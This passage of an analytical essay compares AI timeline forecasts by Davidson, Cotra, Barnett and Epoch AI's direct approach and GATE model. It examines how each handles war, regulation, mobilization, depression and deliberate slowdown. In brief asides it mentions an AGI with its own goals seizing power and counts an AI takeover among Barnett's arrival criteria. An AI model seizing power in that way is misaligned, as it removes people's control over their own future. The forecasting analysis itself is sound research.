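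| Evidence | Observed growth rate | Range Davidson took from it | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor revenue | 6% to 18% | 5% to 20% | Not used |
| TSMC revenue | 14% to 29% | 15% to 30% | 22.5% |
| Munitions output | Mostly 20% to 45%, up to 80% in the US | 20% to 30% | 25% |
| Time to build a factory | 14% to 35% | 10% to 25% | 17.5% |

The average of the three midpoints is just under 22%. Davidson said he would be surprised if the true figure were below 10% or above 40%, and he called his numbers in this part of the study wild guesses informed by weakly relevant data.

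Wartime mobilization helps set one of the model's basic growth rates, although the simulation includes no war and no variable for one. Davidson used wartime production to estimate how fast spending could rise, whereas Cotra's model used the Manhattan Project and Apollo to help estimate how high it could go. Davidson's ceiling, about 1% of world output for a single training run, seldom matters because AGI usually arrives in the simulation before spending reaches it.

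The munitions evidence has little effect on the result. Without it, the estimate of chip growth falls from 22% to 20%, the average of the other two midpoints. In Davidson's simple arithmetic, developers cross one of the four orders of magnitude by using a larger share of the world's chips. The other three take seven and a half years, at about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and the lower chip growth adds less than two months to that.

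Growth at wartime rates would have a much larger effect. The same calculation would give about six years if chip output grew at 45%, and about four and a half at the American rate of 80%. Automation by AI would shorten all of these figures. The model therefore includes only a fairly cautious version of mobilization and leaves out most of what a successful wartime effort might add. To avoid counting the same surge twice, a separate mobilization term should cover only growth beyond 22% or an earlier start.

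### Research after the war and during the pandemic

The estimate for hardware research also draws on state-led efforts. American spending on defence research grew at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962. Civilian research grew at 17% from 1950 to 1966, and space research, which started from a small base, grew at 36% from 1954 to 1966. Davidson combined these figures with the recent growth of research budgets at chip companies and settled on 17% a year.

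Davidson also considered the Covid-19 pandemic. Between January and June 2020, the number of papers related to Covid grew by almost two orders of magnitude. He doubted that scientists new to the field contributed nearly as much as established experts, but the growth made him think scientists were more able and willing to change fields than he had assumed. He therefore treats the pandemic as evidence that research can speed up, though a count of papers does not measure the effects of closed laboratories and factories.

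Faster growth in research spending takes a long time to produce better chips. Davidson fitted a standard economic model of research to past data and found that each doubling of *cumulative* spending on hardware research had led to about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Cumulative spending includes everything from earlier decades, so it responds slowly to changes in yearly spending. If growth in yearly spending rose from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach even 10% growth. Most of the benefit would come too late for a takeoff lasting three to five years.

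A sudden jump in research budgets would take effect sooner, and Davidson worried that leaving one out made his model too conservative. The omission matters for mobilization because a frightened government might double a budget in one year instead of raising its growth rate. But he was unsure whether the field could use that much money well so quickly.

Davidson also described a sudden surge in training, in which one large actor might buy most of a year's output from TSMC or the chip designer Nvidia and carry out a training run 100 times larger than any before it. If the gap were a factor of 100 or less, that run could close it almost at once. A government that requisitioned chips would have the same effect, though Davidson did not say that the actor would be a state. In the simulation, the share of chips used in the largest run rises steadily over several years, so such a seizure appears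 only as a faster rise in that share.

### Regulation, recovery and deliberate delay

Davidson distinguished between how fast AI becomes capable and how fast it changes the world. He trusted his forecasts of capability more, and warned that his measures of impact "don't account for various possible delays". For example, regulation and safety concerns might keep advanced AI out of most of the economy for decades, so its impact would grow slowly even though its abilities had grown quickly. Or rules might prevent almost any economic effect until an AGI with its own goals seized power, and the impact would then come all at once.

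The definition of "readily" does not cover legal obstacles. The simulation treats a task as automated once there has been a large enough training run and there are enough chips to replace the human workers. Davidson acknowledged that regulation or resistance from existing businesses could prevent this in practice. In the model, though, automating a profession legally closed to AI still adds to output, which in turn increases spending on computation.

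He did not expect this to distort the forecast of capabilities much. The most important loops run through AI research and chip production, which do not serve the public directly, so he thought they would face fewer regulations and less backlash from customers. This is a reasonable answer to rules about AI doctors or self-driving lorries, but it doesn't address rules aimed at the loops themselves, such as a cap on training runs or a halt to building chip factories.

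Davidson measures impact partly by the time it takes for annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%. Economies can also grow quickly while they rebuild, so he specifies in a footnote that growth driven by recovery from a war or disaster should not count towards the 5%. This prevents a recovery from being mistaken for the start of takeoff, but the model still has no way to represent the destruction that came before the recovery.

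Davidson's summary groups the main limitations under five headings:

- AI goes into use without delay.
- Capabilities improve smoothly as inputs increase.
- Workers move at once to tasks that AI cannot do.
- Data and training environments play no part.
- Investors' incentives play no part.

Davidson mentioned regulation under the first of these limitations. He used his judgment to adjust for them all, lengthening takeoff by about 30% in general and adding about ten percentage points to the chance that it takes less than a year. His median stayed at three years, but the 90th percentile rose from 12.5 years to 20. He attributed the longer tail to ordinary frictions, such as slow deployment and the work of gathering data, rather than to disruption.

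He said his final probabilities account for normal testing and gradual release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down because of catastrophic risk, such as delaying deployment by more than six months. He also forecast that superintelligence would probably follow AGI within a year "unless we purposefully slow down". Both forecasts are conditional on no deliberate slowdown, and he did not estimate how likely a slowdown is.

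### What the simulations vary

Davidson tested how much the length of takeoff changed when he moved each input from a cautious to an aggressive value. His summary lists the seven inputs that matter most, led by the computation needed for AGI and the size of the gap. The others concern returns to research, bottlenecks, how easily AI can automate research, and how far extra thinking time can replace a larger training run. Growth in chip production is not among them, which fits the small effect of the munitions evidence. However, the result depends on the range of values tested, and Davidson had already judged growth above 40% unlikely.

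The 10,000 simulations draw their inputs at random, but the growth rates of different kinds of AI investment are strongly correlated. When spending on software research grows quickly in a simulation, spending on hardware research usually does too. Runs with fast growth in all kinds of investment roughly resemble a broad national mobilization, while those with slow growth throughout resemble waning interest in AI. But each run draws its values only once, so none includes, for example, a war that ends an investment boom in its fifth year.

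A modeller could still enter some events by hand. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* says that the amount of human labour and "total factor productivity", the part of output not explained by the quantities of labour, capital and computation, are set outside the model. A severe depression could therefore be entered as a fall in productivity. Suppose it reduced growth in world output from 3% to −5% for one year. Spending on computation would then grow eight percentage points less that year, leaving it about 0.03 orders of magnitude lower. That equals about one month of progress at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

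That is almost certainly too small. A real depression would frighten investors, but in the model the share of world output going to AI would keep rising on schedule. The weakness Davidson acknowledged about profit incentives therefore also limits how well his model can represent an economic shock.

Physical destruction is easier to represent because the model tracks the world's stock of chips separately from yearly production. Losing half the stock would reduce effective compute by 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about nine months of growth at the same pace. If the factories survived, they could replace the losses fairly quickly, since Davidson put the stock at only about twice a year's output. A shortage of energy or silicon is harder to represent because, as Davidson told the reader who had asked about incentives, such costs appear only implicitly, through the trend in FLOP per dollar.

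### A reviewer's objection to the missing delays

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer rated the model's lack of deployment delays a problem of medium severity. Davidson had treated the practical difficulty of partial automation as a reason to assume a narrower gap. The reviewer agreed that delays and a narrower gap would both shorten takeoff, but argued that the two could play out very differently. Runaway growth in software requires the time between an advance and its use to shrink towards zero, which cannot happen if reorganising work always takes some minimum time. The reviewer wanted Davidson either to model the delays or to argue that they would disappear as AI approached AGI.

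Davidson expects delays in AI research to be short, which partly answers this, since researchers can adopt a better algorithm faster than a hospital can reorganise its wards. This answer is weaker for chips, because new designs may need new factories, though the model includes an optional lag between design and production.

The reviewer thought there was a good chance that takeoff would come sooner and go faster than in the model, because a new algorithmic technique might produce a sudden advance, so they were not arguing for a later forecast overall. They compared the exercise to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, aircraft or nuclear weapons. On that view, the model's smooth curves could be wrong in either direction even without a war or ban.

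## Epoch's direct approach: a model forecast and a separate judgment about delay

Cotra and Davidson both started from the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation training would take. In 2023 Barnett and Besiroglu started instead from the measured performance of language models, which learn by predicting the next word or part of a word in a text. Epoch AI combined their estimate with projections of spending, chips and algorithms to produce a forecast. Barnett then published his own prediction, which was later than Epoch's forecast partly because he expected regulation and other delays.

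### How much text a judge has to read

Barnett and Besiroglu assumed that an AI whose work is indistinguishable from a human's is at least as competent as the human. For example, if experts cannot tell an AI's scientific papers from those of human scientists, the AI must be at least as good at the work behind them. But an AI might also become competent without imitating people, just as a program can play Go superbly in a style that no human would use. The computation needed for imitation is therefore an upper bound on the computation needed for competence.

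Epoch's measure, k-performance, is the average amount of output a judge needs to see before reliably telling the AI from a human expert. If a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program from another grandmaster, the program probably plays at least about as well as a grandmaster, because nearly all games end in fewer moves.

For text, they used a scaling law that researchers at DeepMind had published in 2022 with a language model called Chinchilla:

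loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the number of adjustable parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. E is the loss that remains however large the model is, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow. Their sum, the "gap", is the average evidence per token that a perfect statistical reasoner would have for judging whether the author is human.

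If a judge starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence, the derivation gives

tokens needed ≈ 1.76 × slowdown ÷ gap

where "slowdown" is how many times more text a human expert needs than the perfect reasoner. Halving the gap doubles the text the judge has to read.

The midpoints of the paper's ranges are about 21,000 tokens of text and a slowdown of 53, so the gap has to fall to about 0.0044. With Epoch AI's listed constants, that takes about 5 × 10^34 FLOP. The gap closes slowly as computation increases, so fooling the judge for ten times as long takes about three million times as much computation.

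The result therefore depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured well. Convergence Analysis, a research group, tested Epoch AI's interactive model in 2024 and found a median date of 2033 with the default settings. Requiring ten times as much text moved the median to 2057. Assuming that human judges need only two to five times as much text as a perfect reasoner moved it to 2076.

Barnett acknowledged these weaknesses when he introduced the method in *A proposed method for forecasting TAI*. He wrote that it "might end up being useless for forecasting TAI", and he considered this the most likely outcome. The scaling law came from internet text, not scientific writing. He also treated research as only writing papers, reasoning that a good paper is the end result of good experiments.

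### The inputs to the interactive model

Imitation gives an upper bound on the training compute required, so Epoch AI lowered the requirement before using it. It took the gap in orders of magnitude between the requirement and 10^25 FLOP, roughly the largest training run at the time, and cut that gap by two-sevenths. This lowers the worked example from 5 × 10^34 FLOP to about 10^32 FLOP.

The ranges below cover the middle 80% of the values the model draws.

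| Input | Default | Basis | Room for an outside event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run in 2023 | $61 million | Estimated cost of GPT-4 | None |
| Growth in spending | 146% to 246% a year | Trend from 2015 to 2022 | Only what the trend absorbed |
| Growth in world output | 0.4% to 4.75% a year | Centred on an OECD projection | Long stagnation, but no sudden crash |
| Largest share of world output spent on one run | 0.0137% to 1.46% | Tentative judgment | Restrictions at the low end, a state programme at the high end |
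| Algorithmic progress | 0.24 to 0.78 orders of magnitude a year, then adjusted | Trend in computer vision, with a staff poll for the adjustment and the limit | Only what the trend absorbed |
| Chip performance | Projected trend, plus up to 250-fold from specialisation | Earlier Epoch AI research and a staff poll | None for shortages or higher prices |

Epoch AI does not give war or regulation as a reason for any of these ranges. The range for the spending ceiling could best accommodate their effects. The model starts with world output of $117 trillion, which puts the ceiling on a single training run between about $16 billion and $1.7 trillion. The upper end is a larger share of world output than the Apollo programme's peak spending was of American output, so it would allow for a very large mobilization. But spending that roughly triples each year would reach the middle of the range by about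 2030. After that, government spending could bring the forecast date forward only if the ceiling were higher.

The model's economic growth input can represent less disruption than its range suggests. In about one simulation in twenty, the world economy shrinks every year, though always by less than 1%. As in Cotra's model, growth affects only the ceiling on spending, so a depression that frightened investors in 2027 would not reduce that year's spending in the model.

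A chip shortage is even harder to enter into the model. The model fixes the price of a leading chip at $5,000, so a user would have to represent a blockade as slower growth in performance. Epoch AI assumes that companies keep chips for three years when performance improves by 30% a year, and for 12 years if it stops improving. Because the model counts all the operations a chip performs in its lifetime, a complete halt in progress would immediately quadruple the computation each dollar buys. In the model, computation would then be cheaper for about five years than if progress had continued.

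As with Cotra's model, other people's inputs may allow more for outside events. Some participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament thought spending could rise sharply because of an international project like the Manhattan Project or competition between the United States and China. Others expected technology companies to cut their budgets. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' answers implied that spending would grow by only 6% to 11% a year. Using their figures for spending and algorithms moved the model's median from 2036 to 2065, but nobody can tell how much of that shift comes from forecasters expecting disruption.

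### The published forecast and its later history

In May 2023 the default inputs gave a median of 2036 and a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050. Epoch AI lowered the compute requirement that July, and in October it raised its estimates of growth in spending and algorithmic progress. The results it now displays have a median of 2029, with a 57% chance by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The remaining 9% comes from simulations with high compute requirements or slow progress, not from simulations cut short by a war or ban.

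Epoch AI offered its model's outputs as an illustration of what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, and warned that they "should not be construed as the authors' all-things-considered views". It added that such models can overstate the chance of very long timelines.

Epoch AI has not kept the model up to date or formally retired it. According to the last entry in the change log, from March 2024, Epoch AI had disabled the interactive controls and left the code available. The next month, its researchers reported that DeepMind's scaling law did not fit DeepMind's own data. Convergence Analysis' *Now this is forecasting* reran a related version of the model with corrected constants and got earlier dates. Epoch AI had told Convergence Analysis that it intended to update the model, but the published version still uses the old constants.

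Epoch AI has since released *GATE*. *The future of AI*, Epoch's overview of its forecasting work, has entries up to July 2026 but lists no new version of the direct approach among its recent publications. Epoch researchers' own forecasts can also be much later than 2029. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years until AI fully automates remote work.

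### Barnett's two timelines

Barnett, who had objected to Cotra's omission of regulation in 2022, put his own forecast in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* in May 2023. He counted transformative AI as having arrived in the first year that one of these things happened:

- World output exceeded its previous peak by 30%.
- World energy consumption exceeded its previous peak by 30%.
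- Fewer than one billion biological humans remained alive on Earth.

Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from war or depression does not count as transformative. The last condition covers an AI takeover, but it does not require AI to be the cause. Under a literal reading, a pandemic or nuclear war that killed enough people would count as the arrival of transformative AI.

Barnett thought transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years, or by 2038, "assuming no substantial delays or large disasters such as war". In a footnote, he specified that this meant no coordinated delays, no substantial regulation, no great-power war or other large outside catastrophe, and no global depression. He also assumed that his basic beliefs about reality were more or less correct.

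Barnett's unconditional view allowed for the possibility that his model was wrong and for all potential delays, including regulation, which he thought would probably be substantial. The essay originally put the median for this view 20 to 30 years away, with a tail extending many decades further. He later changed the wording to "more like 20 years". His revised probability curve has a median of 2045 and gives a 47% chance of arrival before 2043.

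The most likely year on that curve is 2029, 16 years before the median. This shape makes sense for someone who thinks AI could arrive soon if nothing stops it, but that a serious obstacle could delay it for decades. Barnett told commenters that, besides regulation, the long tail allowed for high running costs, safety testing and the possibility that progress on one task would not carry over to others.

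The conditional timeline also involved judgment. Barnett found that Davidson's model, when given a requirement close to his own estimate, produced economic growth above 30% a year in about 2032. He added roughly four years because robots were still unimpressive. The original essay's unconditional median was another 5 to 15 years later.

Epoch AI's interactive model does not include that last allowance. Barnett told a commenter that the model was too aggressive because it left out "exogenous delays" and the chance that the model itself was wrong. He also thought it too cautious because it used an upper bound on the requirement and left out AI's ability to speed up its own development. According to Barnett, that feedback brings full automation forward from 2053 to 2040 in Davidson's model. The two omissions could roughly cancel out, but only by coincidence.

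All the outside events Barnett listed would slow AI down. He discussed mobilization only in replies to commenters, guessing that the US government could gather perhaps ten times as much computing power as any other single actor if it made AI a global priority. He expected developers to expand their largest training runs close to tenfold each year anyway, so this would put the government only about a year ahead. Gathering much more would require building new chip factories, which takes about three years. If he was right, leaving out mobilization matters much less than leaving out delay.

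### Checking a judgment about delay

Anyone can rerun Epoch AI's code with a lower spending ceiling and see how the forecast date changes. Barnett's allowance for delay has no code or separate inputs. He plotted his distributions with and without disruption, which shows the combined effect of regulation, war, depression and errors in the model, but not how much each contributes. Errors in the model are not delays, and could mean that AI arrives sooner than forecast.

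The overall figure also leaves the chance of disruption undetermined. If the conditional probability of transformative AI by 2043 were 60%, Barnett's unconditional 47% would fit either a 22% chance of a disruption that ruled out arrival by then or a 43% chance of one that halved the probability. Someone who disagreed with Barnett about regulation would have to guess which of these he had in mind before adjusting his forecast.

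*Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* urged Barnett and Besiroglu to be "a bit obsessive" about setting out their assumptions, perhaps in a chart. A similar list of the assumptions behind the allowance for delay would need only a probability for each kind of disruption and an estimate of the delay it would cause.

An exchange under Barnett's essay shows that even one such number can help. A commenter noted that Davidson's model, with fairly aggressive settings, gave a 28% chance of full automation by 2030, while Barnett gave transformative AI only a 2% chance by then. Barnett replied that he disagreed most with the model's assumption of no coordinated delays, regulation or war. The commenter thought there was at least a 20% chance of getting through the seven years to 2030 without a significant disruption. Regulators might, for example, restrict the public use of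 AI without slowing research inside companies.

Even if disruption always prevented AI from arriving by 2030, multiplying 28% by 20% gives 5.6%, almost three times Barnett's figure. Barnett agreed that he should probably have said 3% to 6%. He raised his published figure to 5% and later to 18%, but said the second increase mostly reflected the limits of the tool he used to draw the curve. The tool's sliders could not combine a very low probability before 2027 with a steep rise afterwards, so he accepted a curve that he thought put too much probability on the earliest years.

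## GATE: policy as a setting, with no random events

Epoch AI released *GATE*, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in March 2025. Erdil started the project, and Barnett helped set its parameters. Davidson had chosen how fast investment would grow after "wake up", whereas *GATE* calculates how much investment is worthwhile. A change in costs or policy therefore alters spending throughout the simulation. But the model has no random events, so a war or pandemic cannot break out partway through.

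### Three modules and one planner

In the AI development module, spending on computing hardware, hardware research and software research determines the world's stock of effective compute.

The automation module divides that stock between training AI and running it. By default, AI can do every task, including physical work, once training reaches 10^36.5 FLOP, a figure based on Cotra's report. The simulation starts with 10% of tasks automated, and the share begins to rise when training reaches about a millionth of the full requirement. Running an AI system for longer can make up for some missing training.

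The third module covers the wider economy. AI systems work alongside people as "digital workers", and their combined labour and ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, produce world output. Tasks complement one another, so those that AI cannot yet do limit how much the others add to output. Output then pays for consumption, ordinary capital and more AI.

A single imaginary planner makes all the choices for the whole world. In *GATE*, the planner's aim is to maximize

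∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c(t)^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) dt

over all future time t. Here c is consumption per person, and the fraction converts it into well-being. The higher η is, the less an already rich person gains from consuming more. β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and g is population growth, which partly offsets the discount because more people will be alive to benefit. With the default values of 5% for β and 0.25% for g, well-being 20 years from now counts 39% as much as well-being today.

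### The cost of building quickly

The planner cannot buy unlimited hardware at today's price. If x is the computing capacity added in a year as a share of the existing stock, the model's cost equation implies that

price per unit ÷ ordinary price = ((1 + a·x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ·a·x)

The parameter a measures how long the industry needs to expand comfortably, and χ sets how steeply costs rise when it expands faster. Epoch AI set a at two years because a study of 635 chip factories found that construction took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. It set χ at 4, judging that chip supply chains are much harder to expand than other industries.

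| Capacity added in a year, as a share of the stock | Price per unit, as a multiple of the ordinary price | Total bill, as a multiple of the stock's ordinary price |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, enough to replace worn-out hardware | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 1.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 200% | 39 | 78 |

A government that wanted to double the pace of building, from 50% to 100% a year, would therefore pay more than five times as much.

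The equation would also make new chips more expensive after wartime destruction. Suppose the planner is adding 50% a year to the stock of computing hardware and a war destroys half of it. The same order of new chips then equals 100% of what remains, so the price per unit rises from 3.75 to 10 times the ordinary price. That makes sense if the war destroyed chip factories. But the model has a single stock for all computing hardware and does not track factories separately, so the price would rise just as much if the war destroyed only data centres. Davidson's model, which separates yearly production from the existing stock, would allow a faster recovery.

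### Perfect foresight

The planner makes five independent choices for each of 160 years, such as the share of output to spend on software research. A computer program gradually adjusts all 800 numbers together until total well-being stops rising. The planner has perfect foresight, so each choice takes account of everything that will happen later. For example, spending in 2025 depends on what computing hardware will be worth in 2050.

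The planner therefore invests heavily long before AI earns much. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the default planner spends 24% of world output on AI in 2025, or about $25 trillion. Epoch AI put the major AI companies' spending in 2024 at roughly $200 billion. As a share of output, the planner's investment is about 30 times the peak cost of the Apollo programme, so an Apollo-scale mobilization would add very little to it.

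Perfect foresight also leaves no natural way to represent an unexpected event. If a modeller added a war that destroys half the world's chips in 2031, the planner would know about it from 2025 and have six years to prepare. It would probably buy fewer chips in 2030, spend more on software, which the war would not destroy, and finish as much training as possible before the fighting began.

Economists often get round this problem with a one-off surprise, known as an "MIT shock". The modeller first solves the model without the event, then stops the simulation in the chosen year and changes whatever the event would change, such as the stock of chips. The planner makes a new plan from that point, and the modeller joins the two paths. This shows how a war in 2031 would affect a planner who had not expected it, but not how likely the war is. The planner treats the war as impossible before it happens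 and assumes afterwards that nothing like it will happen again.

The published version of *GATE* has no such procedure. A user could try to imitate it by starting a new simulation from the simulated economy's 2031 values, minus the losses. Many starting values are adjustable, but only within ranges meant for 2025. For example, the largest training run has to start between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the simulated economy would probably exceed the upper limit within a few years.

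In one optional version of the model, the planner underestimates the benefits of research. It plans the whole simulation in the first year and follows that plan however well the research turns out. Epoch AI considered a version in which the planner makes a new plan every year and is surprised each time, but had not built it because it would need much more computing time.

### Models with recurring shocks

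Business-cycle models treat shocks as a normal part of the economy. In 2007, Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published a well-known model of the American economy with seven kinds of random shock, including changes in productivity, government spending and interest-rate policy. New shocks occur each quarter. Households and firms know how large these tend to be but not which will come next, and the effects fade as the economy returns to its long-run growth path.

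Decades of data contain many small shocks of this kind, so economists can estimate their usual size and duration. They have far less evidence on great-power wars and none on a worldwide AI ban. Economists also usually solve such models by assuming that the economy stays close to steady growth, which would not be true in a simulation where AI takes over most work.

*GATE* cites Smets and Wouters to support its value for η, not for their treatment of shocks. Economists call η "relative risk aversion", and its value is 1.5 in the text and 1.45 in the list of defaults. Because the default simulation has no risk, η affects only how willing the planner is to give up consumption now for more later.

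A model with perfect foresight can include one kind of random event, a catastrophe that would end the economy and has a constant hazard rate h. Weighting future well-being by the chance of surviving until then has the same effect as raising the discount rate from β to β + h. For example, a 1% yearly risk of human extinction would raise the default rate from 5% to 6%, which is within the permitted range of 3% to 7%, and the planner would invest less. The method works only if the planner's investments cannot affect what happens after the catastrophe, so it does not suit a war that the economy survives. The simulation would also show only the future in which the catastrophe never happens. Epoch AI based its range on the discount rates that governments use to assess public projects and did not cite catastrophe as a reason.

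### Which settings could represent an event

*GATE* names caps on large training runs and taxes on hardware among the policies that users can explore. However, neither the paper's appendix nor Epoch AI's online documentation includes them in its list of inputs to the interactive version. A user who wanted either policy would apparently have to add it to the model's equations.

Neither a tax nor a cap would be hard to add to GATE. A 20% tax would multiply the cost of hardware in the planner's budget by 1.2, and a cap would forbid training beyond a chosen amount. The cap would be stricter than most real proposals because the model treats all training as one run that never ends. Once the planner reached the limit, all training would stop, whereas real developers could keep training new systems below the limit.

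Even a strict cap on training would leave some room for progress. Under the default settings, longer running times can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. If a law capped training at 10^30 effective FLOP, AI could still reach abilities that would otherwise require 10^32.5. Under the model's automation formula, that is enough to do about 39% of tasks, though many would be expensive to run. Without the extra running time, the share would stay at 10%.

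Several listed settings could stand in for outside events, but none is a close match.

| Setting | Default and range | Possible use | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness of hardware costs, χ | 4 (3 to 5) | A chip blockade | Raises costs in every year |
| Time needed to expand hardware, a | 2 years (1 to 4) | Damaged supply chains | Never returns to normal |
| Limit on the world's yearly computation | 2 × 10^38 FLOP (8.6 × 10^34 to 5 × 10^41) | A global cap on computing | The lowest value is far too high |
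| Maximum software efficiency | 10,000 times the 2025 level (50 to 10^8) | A ban on algorithm research | Allows progress until it nears the limit |
| Under-investment in research | Off, or 8 when on (2 to 20) | Taxes or subsidies | Cannot represent a crash programme |
| Population growth | 0.25% a year (−1% to 2%) | A pandemic | Spreads deaths over the whole simulation |
| Yearly loss of ordinary capital | 6.5% (0.3% to 20%) | War damage | The damage never ends |

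Epoch AI based the limit on yearly computation on how much heat the Earth can safely release, though it is the setting that most resembles a legal restriction. The lowest permitted value assumes that computing uses as much energy as the whole world does today. This value is nearly seven orders of magnitude above the computation used to run AI at the start of the simulation, so it could not represent a ban that took effect soon.

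The setting for under-investment, which Epoch AI calls the "R&D wedge", reflects that a company keeps only part of the benefit of its discoveries. At a value of 8, the planner acts as if research were much less rewarding than it is. *GATE* suggests using the wedge to represent taxes and subsidies. A subsidy would lower the wedge, but a user can lower it only until it is off. This restores the level of research that is optimal for the planner, whereas a frightened government might spend far more.

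None of the listed inputs has a start or end year. A value chosen at the beginning of 2025 applies until the simulation ends, so a user cannot enter a five-year moratorium or a tax that begins in 2030. Adding dates to the equations would solve only part of the problem, because the planner would still account for them from the start. That is realistic for a law announced years in advance, since developers might rush to finish their largest training runs before it took effect, but not for an emergency ban.

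Users also have to check whether a surprising result comes from the economics or from the software. In an earlier version of the documentation, Epoch AI advised changing the settings slightly, since a large change in the result would suggest a fault in the calculation. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, found the website slow, and one of his simulations never finished. About a year after the release, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* described the model as having more than forty parameters and optional features that could make it "especially unstable".

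### Uncertainty about what AI can do

By default, the planner knows exactly how much effective compute each stage of automation will take, and that AI will eventually be able to do everything. With an optional feature turned on, the planner still knows how quickly automation will rise at first, but not where it will stop.

In an example from Epoch AI, investors initially see a 50% chance that AI can never do more than half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it will stop at 80%, and a 20% chance that it can do everything. When automation passes 50%, they rule out the first possibility and divide its probability between the other two. After it passes 80%, they are certain that AI can do everything.

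The documentation divides the rejected 50% equally between the remaining possibilities, which gives probabilities of 55% and 45%. The formula in the paper keeps the ratio between them, as the standard rules of probability require, and gives 60% and 40%. The difference is small, but anyone reproducing a result would need to know which rule the program follows.

In this version of the model, the planner is unsure how far automation will go, but the outcome is fixed. Automation always reaches the highest level the planner considered possible, so any surprises are favorable. AI never stops improving early, though the planner may fear that it will.

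A user could reinterpret that fear as political. The equations don't specify why automation might stop at 30%, so the cause could be a law as easily as a technical barrier. The simulation would then show how investors behave when they fear a ban that never comes. Potlogea and Ho tested a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30%, together with a research wedge of 10. Initial spending on AI fell from 24% to about 15% of world output. The wedge alone had made almost no difference, so most of the fall came from uncertainty. Expectations about regulation could therefore greatly affect investment even if none followed.

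The same feature can represent a permanent legal limit. If the planner is certain that AI can never do more than 80% of tasks, automation will stop there, as it might if the law reserved the remaining work for people. But the model ranks tasks only by how much computation they require, so the reserved tasks would always be the hardest to automate. Lawmakers might instead protect jobs that AI could easily do.

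### Limitations and the 23% forecast

According to its limitations section, the *GATE* model omits the supply of training data, technological progress outside AI, competing companies, prices and wages. Workers either move to new tasks immediately or can never move. Planned additions for later versions include rules that stop AI from taking over certain occupations, such as lawyer and judge. The conclusion adds electricity supply and chip manufacturing capacity as constraints that deserve more attention.

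The paper does not list war, pandemics or a ban on AI development among these limitations. The closest limitation it lists is the lack of competition, because a planner without rivals cannot take part in an arms race. But Epoch AI's examples are of companies delaying or speeding up releases of new AI systems, not of hostile states.

Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts, not as its own predictions. The main condition it gives is the technological assumption that AI improves only through more computation and better algorithms. Under the default settings, the model predicts that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027.

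Potlogea and Ho called that figure extremely unlikely to be correct. They recommended using the model for general conclusions, for example that automating even 30% of tasks could greatly speed up growth. The 2027 figure also depends on the planner spending $25 trillion in 2025, which did not happen in reality.

Potlogea and Ho offered several explanations for the gap between the planner's spending and actual investment. Companies capture only some of the benefits of AI, and investors are unsure what it will be able to do. Investors may also expect governments to restrict the use of AI through regulation or to tax unusually high profits. If so, real investment already reflects a risk that the planner ignores. But they could not identify the main cause, so the size of the gap can't be used to estimate how likely investors think regulation is.

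The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (Benzell and Fradkin, 2025), an episode of their podcast, Benzell said the easiest way to reach 23% would be to destroy much of the economy in 2026. Barnett and Davidson had worded their measures of growth to exclude such a rebound.

### What the reviewers wanted to change

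The economist Ben Golub praised the model in a review that Epoch AI published, but thought the single planner limited its use for questions about policy. He recommended adding taxes and subsidies that push investment away from the planner's choice, which he thought would be easy and could be important for timelines. The research wedge is based on the assumption that society invests too little in AI research, but Golub pointed out that society might invest too much. Companies do not pay for harms such as political instability or the loss of control over weapons, and they might overspend when competing for a monopoly.

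Greenblatt had the opposite concern. He found GATE's aggressive scenario much slower than his own median expectation, and thought the model effectively ignored AI systems that are faster or better than people at research. Potlogea and Ho acknowledged this criticism. They explained that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the simulated world economy also grew at an extreme rate, such as above 1,000% a year. The model therefore also excludes another kind of surprise, a sudden advance in software alone.

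With the wedge, investor uncertainty and immobile workers all switched on, the simulated economy still grew by 12% a year by the time AI could do 40% of tasks. GATE's developers were reluctant to keep adding obstacles to make the results look more plausible, because they worried that this might amount to forcing the model to produce the answer they wanted. That concern is reasonable for adjustments chosen to lower a growth rate, but it applies less to a war or a ban, whose probability a forecaster can estimate without looking at the model's results.

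Benzell and Fradkin's main request was to let users set the share of output that the world saves and invests, instead of leaving it to the planner. This change would do the most to let GATE represent outside events. Benzell had suggested it to Epoch AI before the release, and argued that governments influence the share through their budgets and deficits. Fradkin added that a Manhattan Project for AI would imply a very different rate of investment. Benzell also asked for a control for how much governments speed up or slow down the conversion of computation into automation, for example through safety checks or occupational licences.

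If users could set the investment share for each year, they could enter a mobilization as a few years of very high spending and a financial panic as a few years of low spending. But the model would then no longer explain investment by the benefits it brings, which is the feature that most distinguishes it from Davidson's model. Users could keep both features by letting the planner choose the share in normal years and fixing it during an emergency. The planner would still have to be unaware of the emergency until it began, so the program would need the yearly replanning that Epoch AI had decided was too slow to build.

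## A forecast that multiplies in the chance of war, regulation, pandemic and depression

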